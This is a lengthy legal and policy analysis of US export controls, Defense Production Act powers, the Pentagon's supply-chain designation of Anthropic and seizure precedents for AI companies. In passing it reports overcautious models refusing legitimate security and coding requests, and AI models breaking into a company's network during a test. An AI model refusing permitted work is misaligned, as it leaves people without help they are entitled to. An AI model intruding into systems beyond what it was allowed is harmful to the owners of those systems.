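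Export law applies most clearly to the weights, because they are the technology itself. Emailing them to Berlin would be an export on almost any reading. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. It might not reach even those employees, because the deemed export rule excludes machine-readable object code. Mark and Scher argued against free speech protection for weights because they resemble object code. A government that won a free speech case with that argument might weaken its position in an export case.

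The model's answers do reach the user. The regulations define technology roughly as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, so Rozenshtein considers it arguable that working instructions for a controlled hacking tool would qualify. However, the letter named the two models but no particular kind of answer, and Mayer Brown notes that it never identified the controlled items the models were supposedly needed for. Most requests to Fable 5 had nothing to do with hacking. To ban every answer because a few might be dangerous, the government would have to show that the company's filters did not work.

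The order cut off access to Fable 5, but in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had told companies that remote use of software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. The cloud computing industry relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. According to a 2016 rule, a release similarly has to reveal the technology, and potential access to it is not enough. Someone who types a question to Fable 5 gets an answer but does not see the weights or code.

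The government's best counterargument is distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to a huge number of questions. If enough answers can reproduce a good part of the model, selling them may amount to releasing it slowly. *Harvard Law Review* replies that people can also reconstruct source code from object code with effort, yet the rules don't treat handing over object code as a deemed export. Anthropic's own warnings that laboratories such as DeepSeek extract capabilities through distillation make this reply harder for the company to use. But distillation requires an enormous number of questions, which a company can limit or watch for, so it doesn't justify barring a Canadian paralegal from asking a single question.

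Anthropic might also have relied on section 734.7, which exempts widely disseminated software. That would be hard to reconcile with its stronger argument, because if users never receive the model, the company has arguably not disseminated it to them.

The Remote Access Security Act would bring remote use of controlled items under export law. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote use. It is only modest evidence of that, since legislators sometimes write down a power that an agency already has, and only one chamber has passed the bill. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* showed it still with the Senate Banking Committee in August.

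The bureau gave a stronger indication of its view in November, when it tried to stop Chinese companies from renting time on advanced American chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to ship chips to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to such companies. This controls the export of the chips rather than the renting. The bureau would hardly have needed this approach if it had been confident that remote use is itself an export. The same document formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled model weights but was never enforced.

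Other laws would have had their own problems. Sanctions law has a clearer precedent for regulating access, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the statute behind those sanctions forbids controls on "informational materials", and a model's output may well qualify, according to *Harvard Law Review*. Mayer Brown suggests a better option within export law, a temporary category called 0Y521. Commerce could have used it to publish the technical features that concerned it, so that every developer would have known whether its models were covered.

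### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. The letter, Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions. Some concern the missing consultation and the factual basis for the military intelligence finding. Others concern whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and who could decide to restore access. The members asked for a reply by 26 June, which turned out to be the day of the partial exemption.

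No written reply has become public, and the closest thing to an answer is Kessler's testimony. He declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, and said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Pressed on who had made that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. Anthropic says CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two statements can both be true, since a strong safeguard may still be too weak for a very dangerous model, but together they make it harder to see what CAISI could have found in June that required a worldwide ban.

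Representative Ami Bera asked how the government would get the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June executive order. That order disclaims any licensing power, so Kessler was in effect saying that the pressure to come forward comes from export law.

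On 3 August five senators sent the administration nine more questions, in a letter that the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) published. In one that goes beyond the Anthropic case, they ask what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a company, even informally, to change a model or face export controls, and how officials record such demands. A demand made in private could change a product that millions of people use without leaving a record for a court or a journalist to examine.

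The only known lawsuit came from a customer and ended without a ruling. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it wanted a judge to cancel the order and planned to ask for an injunction. Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and that the models' output counted as protected informational material. The government withdrew the order a week later, and Legion dropped the case once access was restored, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

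Without a ruling, the next company will face the same legal uncertainty. Officials have little reason to want one, because an order that lasts eighteen days can win concessions and end before a court considers the arguments. The developer is in the best position to sue, but it also has the most to lose from a long fight. Anthropic, which had filed confidentially for a public share offering only weeks earlier, chose to comply and negotiate.

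### What the order gained and what it cost

The measurable security gain was small. Anthropic blocked one technique, but first it tried to reproduce the results in the Amazon report with less capable models. Several could identify the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. Anthropic is an interested party, but others with access to those models could repeat the test, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. If the result is right, a foreign spy who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could still use other models to do everything the Amazon report had shown Fable 5 could do.

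Officials could still defend a short suspension. The model was three days old, a narrow bypass might have led to a wider one, and the company could restore access later, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a hospital. The government was also able to cut off access in an evening with a letter, because the model ran only on computers the developer controlled or contracted for. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, as there are with machinery that inspectors can count. That is right about open models, which nobody can switch off, but in this case the computers were a chokepoint. The case for caution became much weaker after the first few days, when the company had shown officials its tests and American hospitals and banks still could not use the model to look for flaws in their own systems.

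The government gained more in influence than in security. Without a new law, it obtained early access to future models and a share of a company's computing power, and it warned the rest of the industry. The value of these gains depends on how officials use them. Critics suspected from the start that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion when he welcomed the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities.

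The shutdown did much of its harm to customers. According to Spencer Fane, ordinary contracts didn't properly cover an eighteen-day shutdown, which was too long for the credits that cover a brief outage and perhaps too short to justify ending the agreement. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws. Programmers are still affected because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The senators' letter gives an example of the harm overcautious models can do. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's network during a test in July, the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused too many of its requests.

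Foreign governments learned that an alliance with the United States did not protect their access. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet the order's central sentence made no exception for allies. Government users in allied countries lost the model without warning, and the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American. Semafor reported that European officials and others were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. The senators feared that such customers would turn to Chinese models, and noted that the share price of one Chinese laboratory on the American export blacklist roughly doubled after the shutdown. One share price is weak evidence of what governments will buy, but these customers do have an incentive to switch.

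Woodward and Rogoyski, writing from Britain, don't think most countries can solve this by training their own frontier models, because the cost of staying at the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They recommend a mix of measures, including negotiated access guarantees, shared regional computing centres, and open models that a country can run on its own machines. An access guarantee would help, but after June an ally would want to know whether it bound the Commerce Department as well as the company.

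Open models are a better reserve than they used to be. On 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. In the British and American test in July, Kimi K3 got through the whole simulated corporate network once in ten attempts, well behind the best closed models. It took full control in none of the 41 tasks based on flaws in a browser engine, while the most capable closed models did so in about twenty. A defence ministry that relied on Kimi K3 would have a weaker tool, made in a country it may distrust, and might come under American pressure to give it up. But once the ministry had downloaded the weights, the American government could not disable them by sending a letter.

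## Compelling a company to serve the state

A president who wants to force a company to sell its model would probably use the Defense Production Act of 1950, because an export order can only cut off access to a model. Congress passed the Act to boost production for the Korean War. It leaves a company privately owned but gives the government a claim on what the company makes. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. He did not carry out the threat, and instead punished the company's refusal by excluding it from Pentagon work.

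### What the Defense Production Act allows

Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the powers to compel companies. Rozenshtein (2026) explains them one by one in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, written the day after Hegseth's threat. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, though he concedes a good deal to the government in this analysis.

The power agencies use most is the priority order, which lets the president require a company to perform a defence contract before its other work. If an AI company is short of computing capacity, it must meet the Pentagon's requests before those of other customers. Agencies regularly use priority orders, including to buy software, and the legal basis is well established.

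The president can also make a company accept a contract if it is capable of the work. A related power, allocation, lets him direct who gets materials, services and facilities, on whatever conditions he considers "necessary or appropriate" for defence. Officials used allocation in the Korean War to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian producers, and in the coronavirus pandemic to redirect vaccines and test kits. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, found that officials have otherwise barely used it since the 1950s. The wording is very broad, but there are few precedents to show how far a court would let a president use the power.

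Anyone who deliberately disobeys an order under Title I commits a crime, and the penalty can include a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. An executive would take the prison term more seriously than the fine, which is trivial for a company that Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) valued at $380 billion.

Title VII lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety test results and model weights. Republicans called the reporting rules overreach, and the order no longer applies. A later president could still use Title VII to demand information about a new capability from a company that stayed out of the voluntary testing framework.

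The original Act also let the president requisition property for defence. Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953, so a president who wants to seize a whole company has to find the authority elsewhere.

### Expiry and proposed changes

Congress renews the Act for a few years at a time. The extension in force when Hegseth made his threat ran through September 2026. In June, Trump invoked the Act over weapons production in a memorandum to Hegseth, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. On 8 October, after the expiry date, he announced plans to spend up to $150 million on petroleum production and refineries under Title III, the part of the Act that funds industry, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The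 announcement suggests that the funding power was still in force after September, but it does not establish that Title I was. A company that received an order under Title I would want to check first whether that title was still in force.

In June, Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio proposed a rewrite of the Act. His *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would delete the words "or appropriate" from the main power, so the president would have to consider an order necessary to issue it. Officials could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only during a declared emergency, for up to a year, with one possible 180-day extension. The maximum fine would rise to $100,000.

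Most of these changes would narrow the president's powers, but another provision would let officials waive or revise regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. If those technologies included frontier AI, companies could lose more from this provision than they gained from the others, because some of their best defences are in the regulations, not the Act.

### Three demands on an AI company

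The strength of the government's case would depend on what it demands. Rozenshtein distinguishes between demanding the existing product ahead of other customers, demanding it without its usage limits, and demanding a different model.

The government would almost certainly win a case over an existing product, because an ordinary priority order covers it and nobody disputed that power in 2026. An unreleased model might be less certain. The regulations let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied" unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Anthropic was already supplying Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations when it announced the model, so officials could have called it an existing product. That argument would be harder to make for a model that only the company's own researchers had used.

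Hegseth probably wanted Claude without usage limits, and the law is unclear on whether the government could compel Anthropic to supply it. The government could argue that Claude is the same product with or without the limits, since its weights and abilities don't change, and that the allocation power lets the president set the conditions. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service, that it sells Claude to nobody without them, and that the Act does not clearly let the president order a new product. The regulations partly support Anthropic, because a company can normally refuse a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", but the Commerce Department can override that rule.

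Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the allocation language is broad enough to favour the government slightly. It also helps the government that Anthropic already gave defence customers looser rules than the public, which makes it harder to argue that a fixed set of rules defines the product. However, its defence contracts had always included the two limits in dispute.

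**A different model.** Some of Claude's caution comes from its training, so a new contract would not remove it. The government would have to make Anthropic retrain the model, and its claim to that power is the weakest of the three. Some agencies believe the Act lets the government make companies produce things they don't ordinarily make. Baker argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant this, and the major questions doctrine supports that argument. But the government has a textual argument too, because the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology.

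The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, ruling that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The Pentagon would start from a better position because the Defense Production Act expressly grants power over industry, whereas the FBI relied on a general statute about court orders. But Anthropic could argue that training a model involves editorial choices, and that an order to remove its guardrails would force it to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has not settled whether the First Amendment protects such choices.

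Bullock expected a company that received an order to comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties for refusing, and to ask a court immediately to block the order temporarily. A judge could do so within days. Officials may not need to issue an order at all. Baker writes that simply having a power available is sometimes "sufficient leverage" to get a result by consultation.

### The two limits and the deadline

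The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about terms of use, not a newly revealed capability. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only in April 2026, a month after the penalties. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history, most of which neither side contested.

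The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for defence customers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and officials asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that AI allows a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

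The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic and the Pentagon therefore disagreed less about what the military would do than about who should decide. Anthropic thought the word "lawful" gave too little protection where the law had fallen behind. Hegseth opposed giving a supplier a veto over a lawful operation, and on 9 January he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts.

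Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on Friday the 27th to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

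Amodei publicly refused on the 26th, saying that the company could not agree "in good conscience". The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

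Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, then wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March to justify the designation, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two courts

A supply-chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems. It bars the supplier from some or all government work. Hegseth made his designation under two statutes that have different definitions and different routes to court, so Anthropic had to sue twice. It filed both cases on 9 March.

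| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on defence systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
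| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |

**The California ruling.** Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the penalties in March. In August she ruled that the § 3252 designation, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's announcement violated the First Amendment because they retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She relied mostly on what officials had written. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and sanctimonious rhetoric. Michael's memorandum said the company had become a greater risk partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two limits had been in place for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until the argument became public.

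The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private, but Judge Lin found that it had not proved this. She also held that officials had punished Anthropic without first giving it a fair hearing, and that the company did not meet the definition in § 3252. That statute did not let Hegseth forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated business. Anthropic lost one main claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The judge stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

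She found no evidence for Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon's systems, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect.

**The appeals ruling.** Only the D.C. Circuit can review a decision under § 4713. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

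Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the September opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They relied on the ordinary meanings of two words. To "manipulate" a product can mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function can mean to decline to allow it. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so on this reading it manipulates Claude in order to deny functions. The judges did not doubt that the company's intentions were noble. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

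Anthropic argued that it could not turn Claude off remotely. The majority answered that the military will need newer versions, and that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one. This is a fair point, though the Pentagon tests every version before using it. Tests would catch an obvious refusal but might miss one that occurs only in an unusual combat situation.

The statute also requires the agency to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The majority let Hegseth choose "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. It excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had since made its case to the Pentagon and lost. On free speech, it ruled that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its views on regulating AI.

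Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it refers to subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. She objected that on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce such limits is "not only a risk but a certainty", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

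The majority has a good textual argument in the phrase "any person", since Congress used it in 2018 after using "adversary" in the older law. But the phrase defines who can pose a risk and is little help in deciding which acts count. On that question, Henderson's reading seems more natural, because few people would say that a company manipulates its own product by selling it on stated terms.

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of § 3252, because the definition there is narrower, but the two courts disagree about motive. Both were judging a decision that rested largely on Michael's memorandum, yet Judge Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals court saw no causal link.

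In practice the Pentagon won what it needed most, because § 4713 lets it refuse to contract with Anthropic and stop contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. Judge Lin set aside the much wider bans on other agencies and on contractors' unrelated business.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, either before the same panel or before all its judges. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) adds that the majority relied on a dictionary when the record of Congress's debates points to a narrower purpose. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*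 (2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### Indispensable and a security risk

Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other. An order under the Defense Production Act would have treated Claude as essential to the military, while the designation treated it as something the military had to remove. Rozenshtein found the two hard to reconcile, and Judge Lin counted the contradiction as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

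The government answers that the danger comes from dependence. If soldiers rely on a system, its supplier can do great harm by withholding it, and this danger grows as the system improves. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system the military depends on.

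Michael gave two examples. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation, which news reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. But a commander could reasonably want to know before an operation whether the company objects.

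This answer resolves the logical contradiction. A government that depends on a supplier it doesn't trust can force the supplier to drop its conditions or find another supplier, and Hegseth threatened to do one or the other. It also explains the six-month transition, since the military could not replace Claude immediately. But it does not justify forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude for its payroll.

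It also doesn't fit the negotiations that continued in March. The government told Judge Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. If officials believed this, no contract could have made the company safe, yet the day after the designation, Michael thought he was close to signing one.

### Pressure on suppliers

A designation works as compulsion by pressuring other companies to comply so that they aren't designated too. It doesn't itself give the Pentagon a model. By late February, several companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. Judge Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If the September ruling stands, officials can press a company to drop its usage limits without testing the disputed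 parts of the Defense Production Act in court.

This pressure has limits, because a company with enough other customers can refuse. Anthropic still didn't accept the term, even though it told Judge Lin that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers, many of them alarmed, had contacted it about the penalties.

A few weeks later Anthropic had a capability that the government urgently wanted, and officials got the use of it by cooperating with the company while fighting it in two courts. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos Preview, its most capable model, before offering it outside the company, and then gave government partners access. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also recorded that Anthropic had committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to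 national security customers.

If Anthropic had refused to supply Mythos Preview, the president could have ordered it to accept a contract and serve the government before other customers. The order would probably have been lawful, at least on the company's usual terms, because other organisations were already using the model. But it would have covered only the model that existed in April. If the government had wanted a successor built to its own specification, it would have had to rely on the weakest of the three claims, and the engineers it needed could have resigned.

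## Seizing a company, and what it would cost

When a government compels a company to fill its orders, the owners stay in charge, and some officials may eventually want to take over the company itself. The Defense Production Act no longer lets a president do that, so he would need other legal authority, and the Constitution would require the government to pay for the company. In 1952 Harry Truman tried to take over companies without an act of Congress.

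### Truman and the steel mills

In late 1951 the steel companies and their workers could not agree on a new contract. Federal mediators and a wage board failed to settle the dispute, and the United Steelworkers called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. The United States was fighting in Korea, and nearly every weapon contained steel. A few hours before the strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's mills and keep them running.

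The seizure changed little inside the mills. The order, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), left the managers in their jobs, and Sawyer made the company presidents operating managers for the United States. The companies could keep paying dividends and interest, and Sawyer was to return the mills once he no longer needed them. But he could set the terms of employment, which mattered a great deal to owners in a pay dispute.

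The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 30 April a district judge ordered Sawyer to give up the mills, but an appeals court suspended the order the same day. The Supreme Court heard the case on 12 and 13 May and ruled on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. Annenberg Classroom's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* gives the vote as six to three against the president.

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". Two statutes did allow seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. It called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act as it then stood, "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. Congress had also rejected a proposal in 1947 to let the government seize plants to prevent strikes. Black found that the Constitution did not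 give Truman the power either. A president's command of the armed forces does not let him take over factories at home to settle a labour dispute, and his duty to carry out the laws does not let him make them. Congress, however, could have authorised the seizure.

The justices in the majority did not all share the same reasoning. The encyclopedia entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that all five who sided with Black wrote separate opinions, and that only Black and William O. Douglas insisted on specific authority for a seizure. Chief Justice Fred Vinson and two others would have upheld Truman's order because of the military and economic emergency. A president facing a worse emergency than a steel strike could therefore find some support for a seizure in several of the opinions.

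### Jackson's three categories

Later courts have relied most on the opinion of Justice Robert Jackson. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls it the "gold standard" for analysing executive power, and few constitutional lawyers would disagree. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, sorted a president's actions by what Congress had done about the subject:

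1. If Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication, the president has his own powers plus all those that Congress can give him. Courts start from a strong presumption that a seizure of this kind is valid.
2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the president has only his own powers. He acts in a "zone of twilight" where he and Congress may share authority, and the result is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
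3. If the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb". A court can uphold him only by deciding that Congress had no right to legislate on the matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had already provided ways to take private property, and Truman had used none of them.

If Congress passed a law letting the president take over a frontier AI company, the company would have little chance of showing that he lacked authority. It could still dispute the price or argue that officials were punishing it for its speech, as Judge Rita Lin found they had done with the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

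Without such a law, the president's lawyers would argue that Congress has been silent, since no statute mentions seizing AI companies. The company would reply that Congress gave presidents a general requisition power in 1950, let it lapse three years later, and kept only the milder power to make companies accept orders, which looks much like a refusal. Congress has also left one route to seizure open. The Selective Service Act of 1948, which is still in force, lets the president take over a plant if its owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. Jackson listed this among the procedures that Truman had ignored. The act covers "articles or materials", a phrase that fits an AI model less well than it fits physical goods such as artillery shells. But a president who seized the company without first placing an order would be repeating Truman's mistake. The company would probably win,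 though its case would be weaker than that of the steel companies, which could point to the vote of 1947.

A president would surely also argue that the danger left no time for Congress. Jackson had made a version of this argument himself as Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, when he defended the seizure of a California aircraft plant in June 1941. Truman's lawyers cited that seizure as their chief precedent, but Jackson found the differences between the two cases decisive. One difference was that the aircraft company had been under contract to supply the government, so a president might have a slightly better argument against an AI company with large defence contracts. But Jackson generally distrusted emergency powers, which he thought "would tend to kindle emergencies". He also denied that the military may take property without the support of law merely because it is "important or even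 essential".

The 55 days would matter more to an AI company than they did to the steelmakers. Sawyer could return the mills much as he had found them. Officials who seized an AI company could copy the model weights on the first day, and although a court might later order them to delete the copies, it could not undo what they had learned from the weights. To prevent this, the company would need a judge's order within hours.

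### The railways in 1917

In December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson put the country's railways, a much larger industry than steel, under federal control, and the courts let him. Congress had authorised this in an army spending law of August 1916, which let the president take possession of transport systems in time of war. Under a second law, passed in March 1918, each railway received an annual payment based on its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government ran the lines as a single system and returned them to their owners on 1 March 1920.

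Congress could copy most of this for AI by granting the authority in advance, limiting it to wartime, leaving the shareholders in place and setting a date for returning the company. But the payment formula would not work, because railway income was fairly steady from year to year and a frontier AI company's income is not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent in three months, and considers this growth slow by the company's standards. A three-year average would pay the owners for a far smaller company than the government had taken.

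### What there is to take

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) explains that the clause puts few limits on what the government may take if it pays. The clause covers land, patents, copyrights and company shares. If officials took a company's shares, they would get the whole business, including its contracts, debts and staff. If they took its assets instead, they would get only the assets they had listed.

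Patents are the company asset the government can most easily use without the owner's consent. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, the government and contractors working on its behalf may use any patented invention. The owner cannot stop them, but can sue the government for "reasonable and entire compensation", in effect a licence fee set by a court. This power would be of little use against a frontier AI company, because its best methods are mostly trade secrets.

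In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets recognised by state law also count as property under the Takings Clause. The chemical company Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data about its pesticides. The agency wanted to use the data when it judged competitors' products, and to show some of it to the public. A trade secret's value lies in keeping others out, so the owner loses the property once others see or use the secret, even if the information is still useful to the owner.

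Whether the government owed Monsanto anything depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when the company submitted each set of data. From October 1972 to September 1978 it did so for data marked as trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee would be a taking. From October 1978 the law allowed the agency to use or disclose companies' data, and Monsanto had accepted this as a condition of selling pesticides. Before October 1972 the pesticide law did not address confidentiality, and the Court decided that a company in such a closely regulated industry could not have counted on it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected that a criminal statute already barred officials from revealing trade secrets, which seems a good reason for Monsanto to have expected confidentiality.

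By this reasoning, an AI company's weights and training methods are probably property as long as the company keeps them secret. If it gives the NSA an unreleased model under the voluntary framework of 2026, the agreed terms on confidentiality and intellectual property would be a promise like the one Monsanto had in the 1970s. Congress could weaken the company's claim by announcing that officials may keep and share whatever developers submit from now on. That might not be enough, because in 2015 the Supreme Court refused to apply the Monsanto reasoning to raisin growers, on the grounds that selling an ordinary product is not a privilege that the government grants. The company would argue that a frontier model is also an ordinary product, while the government would compare it to a pesticide.

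The amount of compensation would depend heavily on who received the secret. If the NSA copied the weights and kept them to itself, the company would lose a customer but keep its lead over competitors. If officials passed the weights to another developer, the company would lose that lead, and the Monsanto decision suggests that it could claim the loss in market value. The company could not easily argue that helping a competitor made the taking unlawful, since the Court accepted that sharing one firm's data with others can be a public use if Congress considers it one.

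The company would also find it hard to stop a taking that Congress had authorised. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that the government need not pay before it takes property, so the owner must normally let the taking proceed and sue for money afterwards. If the government has no authority, a court can block the seizure, as happened with the steel companies. But the justices remarked in 1952 that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could collect compensation for an unlawful seizure. An AI company would have to challenge an unauthorised seizure at once, because it could not rely on being paid later.

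### What the government would have to pay

Just compensation normally means market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Courts measure what the owner lost and disregard what the government gained. Even if officials believed a model would win a war, the government would owe no more for it than an investor would have paid.

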